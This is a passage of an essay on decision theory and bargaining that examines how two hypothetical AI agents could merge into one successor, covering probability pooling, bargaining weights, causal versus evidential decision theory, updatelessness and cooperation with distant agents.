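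For more complicated agents, Ngo suggests using prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to choose plans, and voting to settle values. He calls the result coalitional agency and presents it as a tentative research direction. He cites Critch's theorem as evidence that bargaining leads to something like a prediction market. Under the theorem, the parties do bet on their beliefs, but Critch's machine follows a policy fixed in advance, so the theorem gives no reason for them to keep any control after the machine starts.

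### A theorem about pooling

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) formalises part of this programme. It represents an agent as a single probability distribution over outcomes, which serves as both the agent's beliefs and its goals. An agent that wants to pet cats, for example, assigns a high probability to petting cats. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome.

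A group can combine its members' probability distributions in two ways. A linear pool takes the weighted average of their probabilities. A logarithmic pool raises each member's probabilities to the power of that member's weight, multiplies them together across members, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool than under its own distribution.

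For example, suppose A gives three outcomes probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%, and B gives them 90%, 2% and 8%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 90%, 5% and 5%, and the logarithmic pool is about 91.8%, 4.1% and 4.1%. A's expected utility is −0.375 under its own distribution, −0.417 under the linear pool and −0.360 under the logarithmic pool. B's are the same by symmetry. Both lose from linear pooling and gain from logarithmic pooling, which shifts probability towards the outcome they both favour.

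Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never benefit one member without harming another. This follows from a formula they give for a member's gain:

gain = spread of the member's distribution − spread of the pool − distance between them

Here "spread" is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and "distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. An average of distributions has at least as much entropy as its members have on average, so the members' average gain cannot be positive.

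A logarithmic pool can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two, the pool's probability for each outcome always lies between those of the members. If A gives the first outcome 90% and B gives it 60%, any pool moves B towards the outcome they both favour and A away from it. Even with more outcomes, some groups have no choice of weights that benefits every member.

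Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to picking one member at random as dictator. This fits poorly with Ngo's earlier suggestion for voting on values, a random ballot in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. But the theorem does not rule out such a lottery as the basis of a merger, because it covers only a finite list of outcomes, each with a positive probability from every agent, and it compares the pool with what a member would get if its own distribution came true. Parents in a merger instead compare the bargain with a war. The paperclip and staple AIs each gained from their coin toss because fighting was worse, even though each would have preferred to get its own way for certain.

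### Garrabrant's married couple

The researcher Scott Garrabrant also wants groups to be able to value fairness, and is willing to give up the independence axiom of expected utility theory to allow it. The axiom requires that if you prefer Boston to Atlanta, you also prefer an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Boston to an 80% chance of California and a 20% chance of Atlanta. The chance of California is the same in both, so it should not affect your choice.

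In Garrabrant's example, Alice prefers to move to Atlanta and her husband Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if those were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They decide to go to Atlanta if the job falls through, because the plan already favors Bob in the more likely case that he gets it.

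Garrabrant's rule compares options by the geometric average of people's expected utilities, which for two equally weighted people amounts to comparing the products of those utilities. Suppose Alice rates Atlanta at 0.6 and Boston and California at 0.4 each, while Bob rates Atlanta at 0.2, Boston at 0.5 and California at 1.

| Option | Alice | Bob | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.8 |
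| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.370 | 1.28 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.360 | 1.30 |

The sum favours Boston in both comparisons, but the product switches to Atlanta once California is a possibility.

The usual objection to breaking the independence axiom is that it lets others take your money. Once the job has fallen through, someone could offer to let the couple go to Boston for a small fee, and since they prefer Boston to Atlanta they should pay. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse because they are updateless, so they keep to the plan they made when California was still possible. Even if they had never discussed Atlanta and Boston beforehand, they would follow the plan they would have made.

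Commenters suggest that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, but Garrabrant assumes they have no efficient way to do this. Another objection is that an ordinary utility function could treat "Atlanta after losing the job" as a different outcome from "Atlanta". This would reproduce the couple's choices but add a preference about lost jobs that neither of them has.

The couple may not need either device if they know all their options in advance. A merged agent that puts a weight of 0.65 on Alice and 0.35 on Bob would choose California if the job came through and Atlanta if it did not. It would satisfy every axiom and carry out their plan. But the couple may have to set the weights before they hear about California. Knowing only about Atlanta and Boston, they might choose equal weights, and would then be stuck with Boston.

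### Mergers that the parents can actually build

cousin it uses the same reasoning against Ngo. If a merger leaves the parties short of the Pareto frontier, another merger would be better for both, so they should choose that one instead. That brings them back to an agent that maximises a weighted sum, after some coin tosses if necessary.

Ngo replies that the parties may be unable to build such an agent safely. A married couple who divide up their decisions may sometimes work against each other because they had no chance to talk. They could avoid this if one spouse made every decision and weighed the other's wishes fully. But the other spouse would refuse, because once the first had all the power, nothing would make them keep giving the other's wishes full weight. Ngo thinks countries put up with the inefficiencies of democratic competition for the same reason.

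Suppose A and B can either merge completely or keep joint control and waste 10% of the resource. With joint control, a 64–36 division of what remains is worth 0.57 to B, compared with 0.6 from a complete merger that works as planned. B should choose joint control if it sees more than about a 5% chance that the successor would secretly serve only A.

Dai raised secure joint construction in this exchange because it would let each party check the successor before giving up power. Ngo then raised the objection about unreadable neural networks. So they disagree mostly about whether the parties can read each other's goals. Ngo says this too, and concludes that merging depends more on having legible goals than on being an expected-utility maximiser. Companies can buy one another partly because they have a fairly clear goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries, such as those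 that became Spain, because a dynasty's interests were much simpler than its subjects'.

### Shared values without trust

Ngo later distinguished centralised agents, which are more efficient, from distributed agents, whose parts have more autonomy and which cope better with the unexpected. A coalitional agent would ideally have both advantages, though Ngo admits that robustness is hard to define formally.

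Dai asked what this implied for a group of independent agents that share the same values, perhaps because they bargained to reach a compromise. Such a group has no leader, but its members have no reason to lie to one another. AIs that merged but kept their own hardware would be one example.

Ngo answered that agents can share values and still not trust each other, like citizens who all hate a dictator but cannot act together. Dai objected that those citizens do not share values in the relevant sense, since each would rather let someone else take the risk. Ngo conceded that this was only the closest example available, but argued that even agents with identical utility functions might not be sure the functions were identical, so each would prefer to hold resources itself.

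Suppose one machine can turn a unit of resource into 1 point of merged score, and another can turn it into 1.1. If a machine with the wrong goal would produce nothing of value, the first should hand the unit over only if it is at least 91% sure that the second shares its goal. At 85%, it would keep the unit, and the merged system would lose the extra 0.1 points even if all its machines shared the same goal.

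Ngo thinks distributed agents can overcome this through "procedural values" such as honesty, and cites small towns where people leave goods for sale beside an unattended cash box. Dai thinks ordinary game theory explains this example, because a thief would risk their reputation for very little. Dai expects such habits to matter less when the stakes are large, but admits that decision theorists, after many years of trying, have no good account of how advanced agents with different values would coordinate.

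### What the parents keep back

The parties to one of Ngo's coalitions still exist after the agreement, with their own goals and some power to act on them, so they can reopen its terms. A and B could not do this after a complete merger.

Suppose everyone learns that the parents' forecast was wrong and that B would have been certain to win the war. This time B still exists and has kept enough weapons to be sure of beating the merged agent. War would leave B with 49% of the resource, for a utility of 0.7, and A's goal with nothing. The merged agent would score 0.3 if it fought and about 0.708 if it raised B's share to just over 49%. It would therefore give way because of B's weapons, whether or not the original forecast was wrong.

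How far B can renegotiate depends on how much it kept in reserve. Winning the war is worth 0.7 to B and keeping the present terms is worth 0.6, so B can credibly threaten to fight only if its chance of winning is above about 86%. If the merged agent grows faster than B's reserve, that chance will fall, and a merger that B could at first have renegotiated will become permanent without anyone agreeing to that. Until then, A has the same reason as before to keep its own army.

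## Which decision theory the merged agent follows

Even if A and B disarm, hand over everything, and get exactly the merged agent they designed, they may be unable to predict what it will do. They know its utility function, but that function ranks outcomes, and the agent has to choose between acts. Harsanyi's theorem covers how the agent should rank lotteries, but the agent still needs a decision theory to work out which lottery each act amounts to.

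### One goal, two choices

Imagine that the merged agent meets another merged agent, which two other parents built to the same design but with a different utility function. The two play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. This is what the merged agent scores on its own utility function:

| | Near-copy cooperates | Near-copy defects |
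|---|---|---|
| Merged agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Merged agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The near-copy's payoffs mirror these. Because the two agents reason almost identically, the near-copy matches the merged agent's choice 90% of the time, whichever choice that is.

If the merged agent follows evidential decision theory, it expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting, so it cooperates. If it follows causal decision theory, it treats the near-copy's choice as fixed, with some probability p of cooperation. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so it defects whatever p is.

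MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, write the two theories in a form that shows where they part. Both add up the value V of each possible outcome O, multiplied by a probability:

evidential value of an act = sum of P(O | act) × V(O)

causal value of an act = sum of P(act ⇒ O) × V(O)

P(O | act) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. P(act ⇒ O) is the probability that the outcome would occur if the agent were to perform the act. A and B have agreed on V, but their agreement doesn't specify which probability the successor should use.

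Which decision theory earns more depends on the problem, so the merging agents can't choose one on that basis alone. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that invests in shares and sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. An evidential agent that receives the demand pays because paying is a sign that there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. On average this agent loses $100.2 million, while a causal agent, which refuses, loses $0.6 million.

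*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a rule meant to succeed in both kinds of case. A functional agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. It cooperates with the near-copy, which computes nearly the same function, and refuses to pay over the scandal because the scandal doesn't depend on that function.

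### Settling it before the merger

If A and B follow the same decision theory, they will agree on which successor to build, but that successor may not follow their theory. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both that box and $1,000 in plain view. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind. A causal agent takes both, since its choice cannot change what is in the box. The predictor usually foresees this, so the agent usually leaves with only $1,000.

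Suppose A and B are causal agents who expect a predictor to examine their successor next year. While they are writing its program, they can still affect the prediction, so they write a successor that takes only the closed box. *Son of CDT* (causal decision theory), an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes this design. The successor takes only the closed box if the predictor examined it after the parents wrote it, but takes both boxes if the prediction is based on an earlier examination of the parents. Two evidential parents would also want a successor that departs from their own theory. Before any demand arrives, they would prefer one that refuses to pay the researcher, although they would pay if the demand came to them.

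If A follows causal decision theory and B follows evidential decision theory, they must also bargain over which theory the merged agent will follow. Suppose the near-copy already exists, its makers reasoned much as A and B do, and each point of merged score is worth 1 to each parent. A thinks a successor that cooperates loses 1 point by doing so. B expects a score of 1.8 from a successor that cooperates and 1.2 from one that defects, so B thinks defecting loses 0.6. If the parents can compensate each other one for one, A can offer B between 0.6 and 1 to accept a defector, and they will build one.

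With other payoffs, B would get its way. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the dilemma, perfect twins each get $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A thinks cooperating wastes $1,000 and B thinks defecting wastes $999,000, so B can easily afford to buy A's consent. In both games, the parent that thinks more is at stake gets its way, whether or not its theory is correct.

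If A and B avoid the argument by letting the successor choose its own decision theory, they still settle the matter, only less deliberately, because the successor needs a decision procedure to make that choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider the same idea for human programmers who would rather leave decision theory to their AI. Starting with causal decision theory leads to something like Son of CDT, and other starting points may lead elsewhere.

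### Averaging two decision theories

The parents might prefer to compromise between the two decision theories, as they did with their utility functions. MacAskill and colleagues discuss such a rule for a single agent that is unsure which theory is right. The rule weights each theory by the agent's credence in it, then picks the act with the highest weighted average of evidential and causal value. This is easier than averaging utilities in one respect, because the two theories here share one value function, whereas Alice's 10 and Bob's 10 had no common unit.

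In the game against the near-copy, cooperating gains 0.6 by the evidential calculation and loses 1 by the causal one. The averaging agent therefore cooperates only if the weight on evidential decision theory is above 62.5%. In the game with the million dollars, a weight of 0.1% is enough. So the parents can't tell from the weights alone how often their successor will side with either theory.

MacAskill had set out the idea earlier in a LessWrong post, *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, under the name wdmacaskill (2013). He supports it partly because people's intuitions seem to depend on the stakes. In one example, the visible box holds the means to save a million children. The closed box holds the means to save another million, plus a stick of gum, but only if the predictor expected you to take that box alone. With a perfect predictor, evidential decision theory recommends leaving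 the visible box to get the gum. MacAskill thinks this is clearly wrong, and that giving some weight to causal decision theory explains why. Yudkowsky replied that a slight doubt about the predictor would explain it just as well.

Averaging also causes a problem when many agents face the same choice. MacAskill and colleagues describe a Newcomb problem with one dose of a cure in the visible box and ten in the closed box if the predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. With a perfect predictor, the evidential calculation favours taking only the closed box by nine doses, and the causal calculation favours taking both by one dose. If N agents face this problem and all choose alike, the evidential difference grows to 9N doses for an agent that cares about patients everywhere, while the causal difference stays at one. Even with a 99% weight on causal decision theory, that agent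 takes only the closed box once N reaches 12. Alexander's AIs want paperclips or thumbtacks wherever they can be made, so a parent that bargained hard for causal decision theory could get a successor that hardly ever acts on it.

wdmacaskill distinguishes a causal and an evidential way to evaluate the average. An agent unsure which version of the averaging rule to use needs a third rule to decide between them, then a fourth, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and leave it unsolved. I think it matters less to parents, who could write fixed weights into the successor's design.

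The philosopher Robert Nozick's version treats both theories as having some force of their own, and a commenter on wdmacaskill's post points out that it faces no regress.

Giving the two decision theories fixed weights would still leave the parents short of the Pareto frontier. Suppose the successor faces two Newcomb problems, one with paperclips, which only A values, and one with thumbtacks, which only B values. In each, the visible box holds one item and the closed box may hold ten. A, the causal parent, wants the successor to take both boxes of paperclips. B, the evidential parent, wants it to take only the closed box of thumbtacks. A successor that did this would satisfy both parents, since neither cares about the other's problem. But an agent that averages the theories with equal weights takes only the closed box in both problems, and A thinks this wastes a paperclip. The parents would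 do better with an agent that followed neither theory as a whole but used A's for paperclips and B's for thumbtacks, much as the machine in Critch's theorem uses each player's own beliefs.

### What the merged agent can still revise

After the merger, the agent can keep thinking about decision theory and rewrite itself when it finds an improvement, but it uses its current theory to judge what counts as an improvement.

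Soares and Fallenstein apply this to a causal agent that cares only about its own payoff. Somebody is going to copy the agent and make it play the prisoner's dilemma above against the copy. The agent can rewrite itself before the copying, and both versions can rewrite themselves afterwards. Before the copying, the agent sees that the copy will inherit any change it makes to its program. If it becomes a cooperator, both will cooperate and it will get 2 instead of 1, so it makes the change.

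If the agent misses that chance, it will not take the later one. The copy now exists separately, so the agent reasons that rewriting itself would have no effect on what the copy does, even though the two are identical and if one rewrote itself the other would too. The agent's preferences are the same at both times, but it can cause less at the later one.

A merged agent that follows causal decision theory would therefore rewrite itself to cooperate with predictors that examine it after the rewrite, but keep defecting against those that examined it before. According to Arbital, any further agents it builds would make the same distinction.

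Soares and Fallenstein use a second blackmail case to show how firmly the agent keeps to that position. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original program and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent has time to rewrite itself so that it would refuse. The researcher can work out from the original program whether the agent would do this, and if so, would not release the virus. But a causal agent reasons that the prediction depends on the old program, which it can no longer change, and that if the virus is coming anyway, it is better to be able to pay. In some models of the case, the agent would even spend $49 million to avoid being made immune to the blackmail.

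An agent that began with a better theory might have no such blind spot, but it still could not use that theory to change the terms for A and B. The weights of 4/7 and 3/7 are part of the utility function, and a decision theory only determines how to pursue that function. Suppose the merged agent becomes updateless and concludes that two updateless parents would have agreed to an even split, because neither would have known in advance which would be stronger. Under its utility function, an even split scores 0.707 and the current split scores 0.714, so the agent keeps the current split.

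The merged agent would change the division only if doing so better served the agreed goal. If distant agents rewarded even splits by increasing its resources by more than about 2%, an even split would score higher. A new decision theory might lead it to notice or accept such an offer when the old one would not. But it would make this trade to serve that goal, with the weights unchanged, so it can keep reflecting on decision theory indefinitely without reopening the bargain.

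### Procedures closed under merging

The parents would have less to argue about if they already followed a decision procedure that they would both want their successor to follow. In a 2019 discussion of Critch's theorem, Dai suggested that if advanced AIs merge, they will use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging. A procedure is closed under merging if two agents that follow it would choose to merge into an agent that also follows it. The term comes from mathematics, where the whole numbers are closed under addition because the sum of two whole numbers is always a whole number.

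Theorists already ask whether a decision procedure is closed under self-modification, meaning that an agent following it would not want to switch to another. Causal decision theory fails this test. Ordinary expected-utility maximisation also seems not to be closed under merging, since Dai's two AIs with different guesses about the safe refused to become a single maximiser with averaged beliefs.

Dai guessed that updateless decision theory might already be closed under merging, if we set aside uncertainty about logical facts, but had not spent much time on the question. A construction by cousin it gives a reason to take the guess seriously. Its agents have no separate probabilities, only utility functions over combined outcomes, each of which describes what happens in every possible world at once.

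For the parents who disagreed about rain, A's function is 0.8 times its utility in the rainy world plus 0.2 times its utility in the dry one, and B's has these numbers reversed. Any efficient merger maximises a weighted sum of the two functions. That sum is itself a utility function over combined outcomes, so the merged agent is the same kind of agent as its parents. With equal weights, it favours A by 4 to 1 if it rains, as Critch's machine does, but its goal never changes. The construction assumes that the parents can list every possible world and work out what each policy would lead to in each one.

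The nearest formal results concern self-modification. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch proofs in *Understanding Trust* for two versions of updateless decision theory. In the later version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. For any policy under which the agent rewrites itself, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without the rewriting. If the world responds only to behaviour, both policies are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

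Some such condition is unavoidable. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor that rewards only agents whose rule is to pick the option that comes first alphabetically. Almost any sensible agent would abandon its decision theory to get the reward.

The earlier version chooses one response at a time, so its choices can be badly coordinated. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent presses a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one and gets only $5. The proofs for this version therefore need further assumptions that rule out such failures. Two parents with different goals and beliefs would have little reason to assume that kind of coordination.

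Logical facts are harder to handle. An agent may be unsure whether the trillionth digit of pi is even until it calculates the digit, although only one answer is possible. If A and B disagree about the digit, their list of possible worlds has to include one where arithmetic gives a different answer, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory way to reason about such worlds.

An updateless agent also needs a starting point from which to choose its policy. Demski and colleagues note that an agent that has barely begun to think could believe almost anything, so its commitments at that stage would be close to arbitrary. They want the agent to take later calculations into account whenever that is an advantage, and they conjecture some conditions that might make this possible. Their conjecture is about a single agent that can rewrite itself, so even if it is correct, we still wouldn't know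 what two such agents would build together.

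## What is lost by merging before reflecting on decision theory

If two parents, A and B, merge before they know which decision theory they would endorse, they still have to rely on one to judge what they could expect without a deal and whom to make a deal with. The results of those judgements go into the weights. Their successor can keep studying decision theory and might solve problems that A and B couldn't, but what it learns won't change the weights.

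### A bad bargain

A parent's expectations if talks fail depend on how it thinks about the other side's commitments. Macé, Clifton and Kollin use a version of Chicken in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In their version, Alice's opponent moves first and can predict her perfectly. Alice gets −10 if neither swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and 0 if only her opponent swerves.

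Once Alice sees her opponent dare, swerving is better than crashing. Her opponent knows she will think so and therefore dares. If Alice were an agent that dares whatever she sees, her opponent would predict that daring leads to a crash and would swerve, so she would get 0 instead of −1. She loses a point by treating her opponent's move as fixed when it depended on a prediction about her.

Suppose B has bound itself to strike first if talks fail. A first strike would give B a 5/7 chance of winning, so war would be worth 0.2 to A and 0.5 to B. Without the first strike, A would be more likely to win, and war would be worth 0.5 to A and 0.2 to B, as in the running example. A has never examined its decision theory, so it takes B's commitment as given and bargains from (0.2, 0.5). A would instead bargain from (0.5, 0.2) under the decision theory it would endorse on reflection, since B made the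 commitment only because it expected A to give way.

| | Bargaining from (0.2, 0.5) | Bargaining from (0.5, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of the resource | 36% | 64% |
| Utilities of A and B | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.6 |
| Weights of A and B | 3/7 and 4/7 | 4/7 and 3/7 |

The example stipulates both disagreement points rather than deriving them from a decision theory, and there is no settled method for deriving them. Treutlein needs a disagreement point for distant agents who never negotiate, and considers two candidates. One is the outcome if each agent pursues its own goal, and the other is the outcome if each chooses the threat that most improves its bargaining position. Threats seem out of place among agents who cannot communicate, but bargaining does too, and Treutlein leaves the question open.

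If A bargains from the first point, it settles for 0.6 instead of 0.8. The merged agent may later work out the better decision theory and see where A went wrong. But it refuses to correct the mistake because doing so would lower its score, by its own weights, from 0.714 to 0.686, as in the case of the reversed odds.

A still does better than it would have in a war, even by the more favourable estimate of 0.5. But it might do worse under a more drastic commitment. Suppose B's first strike would guarantee victory, so A bargains from (0, 0.7). The Nash bargain then gives A about 18% of the resource, for a utility of 0.43. If A had valued the alternative at 0.5, it would have turned this down, so by relying on its unexamined theory, A accepts a merger it should have refused.

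However, ignoring B's commitment is a good policy only if B is likely to predict it. If B commits without predicting A's resistance, and A holds out for 0.8, they fight a war worth 0.2 to A. Let q be the probability that B would have foreseen the resistance and never made the commitment. A policy of resisting is then worth 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which is more than the 0.6 A gets by giving way only if q is above 2/3. A therefore can't tell whether giving way was a mistake without knowing how well B predicts A.

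A parent can also accept poor terms because it has not thought of a better strategy. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Clarifying ‘wisdom’*, gives the example of Alice, who is so worried about conflict with Bob that she commits to accepting any offer above 20%. She has not thought of Yudkowsky's proposed policy of refusing unfair offers just often enough that the other side does not gain by making them. Suppose an even split is fair and Bob offers her 21%. If she accepts with a probability just below 63%, Bob can expect slightly less than the 50% he would get from a fair offer. Alice would have preferred this policy had she known of it, and it would have given her more bargaining power.

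### Distant partners

A and B may also have reason to cooperate with agents they will never meet. Oesterheld uses a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter in which 20 players, who cannot communicate, each choose between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each player gets $5 if they all take the money and $38 if they all give. Under evidential decision theory, players who know that they think alike should give, just as the psychological twins should cooperate. Oesterheld argues that the universe is probably large enough to contain many civilisations in the same position, which cannot reach one another but can further one another's goals.

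In the simplest version, each agent can either produce b units of utility for its own goal or produce c units for each of k other agents, picked at random. If all agents make the same choice, an agent that helps others can expect to receive k × c in return. It should therefore help whenever k × c is greater than b, without giving its own goal special priority. This reasoning supports the impartially weighted sum, or "compromise utility function", that Oesterheld wants all the cooperating agents to maximise. Agents that favoured their own goals would miss some of the swaps that are possible when everyone uses the same weights.

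Oesterheld shows that agents can maximise a compromise utility function without knowing what all the others are doing, if each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from different parts of the universe. Each agent can then maximise the function in its own region. Oesterheld would set the weights so that everyone expects to gain equally, perhaps in proportion to the resources they contribute, but does not settle on an exact definition of the gain.

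A merger can keep A and B out of this wider bargain. If they build a successor that follows causal decision theory, it will normally not join, because nothing it does can cause distant agents to help it. It might rewrite itself to cooperate with a predictor that was going to examine it, but it would not do so to join this bargain, because the distant agents will never examine it.

If the successor does join, it brings the weights from A and B's local bargain. Suppose it joins as a single member, with weights of 3/7 on A's goal and 4/7 on B's. Distant agents that help it will then serve the two goals by those weights, so A's mistake about B's first strike affects regions that B's weapons could never reach. If A and B had joined separately, the distant agents would have had no reason to care which of them could win a local war.

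The merged agent might also receive less help than A and B would have received in total as separate agents. If the compromise gives every member the same gain, A and B get one share instead of two. If gains are proportional to resources, merging doesn't change the total.

### Weights from the wrong day

Weights that suited A and B when they merged can also be wrong for a wider bargain. Oesterheld illustrates this with a cake machine. A likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and B has the opposite preference. Tomorrow each will be able to press one of two buttons on a distant machine. One button sends some cake to the person who presses it, and the second sends 20% more cake to the other person. The machine makes only one flavour, and they don't yet know which.

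If they choose weights today, equal weights are the natural choice, since their positions are symmetrical. All the cake then goes to whoever prefers the flavour. If they wait and learn that the machine makes vanilla, A will object to an agreement that gives it nothing. They might then count A's utility double, which makes a vanilla cake equally valuable whoever eats it. Each will then press the button that sends more cake to the other.

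Suppose the smaller amount is one cake, a cake is worth 2 to someone who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other person, and both flavours are equally likely.

| Agreement | Utilities of A and B if vanilla | Utilities of A and B if strawberry | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1.5 |
| Weights chosen after they learn the flavour | 1.2 and 2.4 | 2.4 and 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Weights chosen before they learn the flavour | 0 and 4.4 | 4.4 and 0 | 2.2 |

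Oesterheld recommends "updateless weights", which the agents choose as if they did not yet know whom the facts would favour. Both should commit to these weights on the first day, although one of them will get nothing on the second day.

Suppose A and B merge after learning that the first machine makes vanilla, and they write the double weight for A into the merger. B agrees because it gets 2.4 that day, compared with 2 on its own. But half of the later machines make strawberry, and the merged agent gives all of that cake to A because it still counts A's utility double. Over the long run A averages 2.8 and B only 1.2, which is less than the 1.5 B would have had with no agreement. B's mistake was to permanently accept weights that suited the first machine. In Oesterheld's wider bargain, opportunities in other parts of the universe would play the role of the later machines.

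Oesterheld doubts that new information would shift the weights much once agents had accounted for a few basic facts. To know that the wider bargain favoured one goal, an agent would need reliable knowledge of what others could do across the universe. If that is right, A and B could choose reasonable weights fairly early, provided they were thinking about the wider bargain.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, an essay on Oesterheld's proposal, questions whether there is a right day on which to make the choice. (MSR, or multiverse-wide superrationality, is his name for this kind of cooperation.) The essay describes two brothers sharing a pizza. If neither had known who would be hungrier, both would have agreed to give the hungrier one more, so perhaps they should divide it that way even when they do know.

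Agents with different goals have no obvious point at which they were equally ignorant. They might go back to when they first understood the case for updatelessness, or to a purely logical starting point that ignores everything they have observed. The same set of weights could be right from one starting point and wrong from another. By the time an agent considers committing, it probably has some idea whether its goal would benefit. If it commits because it expects its goal to benefit, it can't assume that agents with the opposite expectation will commit too.

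Reflection might even show A and B that they don't need to merge. If they reason like the twins in the prisoner's dilemma, each can take its own decision to disarm as evidence that the other will disarm. They could then keep the peace while remaining separate and able to change their minds. But this is more promising for distant agents than for neighbours like A and B, who would be watching each other closely. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* notes that the correlation between two agents' decisions may break down once one can check what the other has done.

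### A mistake by what standard?

These examples assume that A would come to endorse a better decision theory, and that we could recognise it as better. DiGiovanni uses the term "wisdom concepts" for subjects where this is difficult. Our views about a wisdom concept help determine what we would count as a catastrophic mistake, but no objective test clearly shows which views are correct. Examples include decision theory, what makes a belief rational, and what an agent can infer from its own existence.

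DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with two copies of an AI that has mastered every subject in which success can be measured. They are deciding whether to trade with superintelligences in other universes. The first copy asks how likely it is that distant minds that love pointed shapes make decisions the way the copies do. The second answers 0.213 and defends its method by pointing to past accurate predictions and good results. The first asks why past results in other settings should justify the method here, and what makes a result good.

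They think of asking some copies of themselves to reflect on it, then realise they are already doing this. Finally, they look up what their developers believed, intending to idealise those views, but find they do not know what "idealise" means.

The argument is that ability in subjects with measurable answers may not lead an AI to the starting views its makers would endorse on reflection. If its starting views are poor, later AIs will inherit them, and no test will reveal the problem. DiGiovanni therefore thinks people cannot leave all of this to future AIs, though the essay mostly surveys open questions and does not estimate how much harm a poor starting view would do.

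Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that the obvious reply, that agents should adopt whichever decision theory wins, gives very little guidance. Depending on what "winning" means, either a very wide range of beliefs and decisions will count as winning, or winning will measure something other than what the agent ultimately cares about unless substantive assumptions are added.

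In A's bad bargain, for example, a version of A that gives in to B's commitment and one that would have resisted disagree about whether 0.8 was ever available. They agree on the odds of war and on when B made its commitment, and both prefer 0.8 to 0.6. The first thinks 0.6 was the best A could get because B had already committed. The second thinks A could have followed a policy that would have kept B from committing.

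An experiment would not settle this dispute. Suppose we watched a thousand agents that give way and a thousand that resist, all bargaining with good predictors, and the resisters got more. A defender of causal decision theory could accept this result and reply that the resisters had better opportunities, because few of them faced an opponent that had already committed. The two sides would still disagree about whether an agent should get credit for the opportunities its own disposition brings.

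Even parents who agreed on a decision theory might disagree about what it recommends. DiGiovanni points out that two followers of evidential decision theory can mean different things by cooperating with distant agents. One may mean committing to help anyone who makes the same commitment, while the other means taking a single helpful action now. The recommendation can also depend on which account of rational belief the agent accepts, and using either account to choose between them would be circular.

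By the merged agent's standard, A's bargain was not a loss, since no available division scores higher. But A has to decide before the merged agent exists, using its own present standard. If A trusts its future reflection more than its present decision theory, it has a reason not to lock in terms based on that theory. It has no such reason if it regards any change to its decision theory as damage, the way Omohundro's book-loving agent regards the arsonist's new goal.

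Most agents would probably trust some kinds of reflection but not others. DiGiovanni leaves open which changes of view count as progress and which count as manipulation or arbitrary drift. Two careful versions of A might also reach different conclusions. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, thinks it unlikely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, partly because the outcome may depend on their training and history. So A may know that it would regret the merger after some courses of reflection but not others, and have no neutral way to choose between them.

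### Who bears the loss

When A settles for 0.6 instead of 0.8, B gets 0.8 instead of 0.6. Both divisions are on the Pareto frontier, so nothing is wasted. If each parent is equally likely to make the mistake, the risk lowers each one's expected utility by only about 1%, the same as the risk of reopened terms did earlier. The risk is more serious for a parent with reason to think its own decision theory is the weaker one.

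In the cake example, A gains 0.6 from the permanent double weight compared with updateless weights, and B loses 1.0. Other mistakes leave both parents worse off. Suppose the merged agent could either add 1 point to its own score or produce 3 points for a distant agent, and that similar agents would produce 3 points for it in return. If it follows causal decision theory and so stays out of this wider bargain, it gets 1 point instead of 3. A and B then both have less to share, whatever their weights. This assumes that the distant agents exist and that their choices closely match the merged agent's. A causal decision theorist would also deny any loss, since the agent's choice could not have caused it to receive the 3 points.

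Weights that differ between regions can also hurt both parents. In the example with two metals, A values iron twice as much as zinc and B the reverse. Suppose that two distant regions each have 50 units of each metal. The merged agent controls one region and, after a bad bargain, has a weight of 0.3 on A, so B gets everything there. Agents in the other region have a weight of 0.7 on A, so A gets everything there. Each parent ends up with a utility of 150. If both regions had used equal weights, A would have received all the iron and B all the zinc, for a utility of 200 each.

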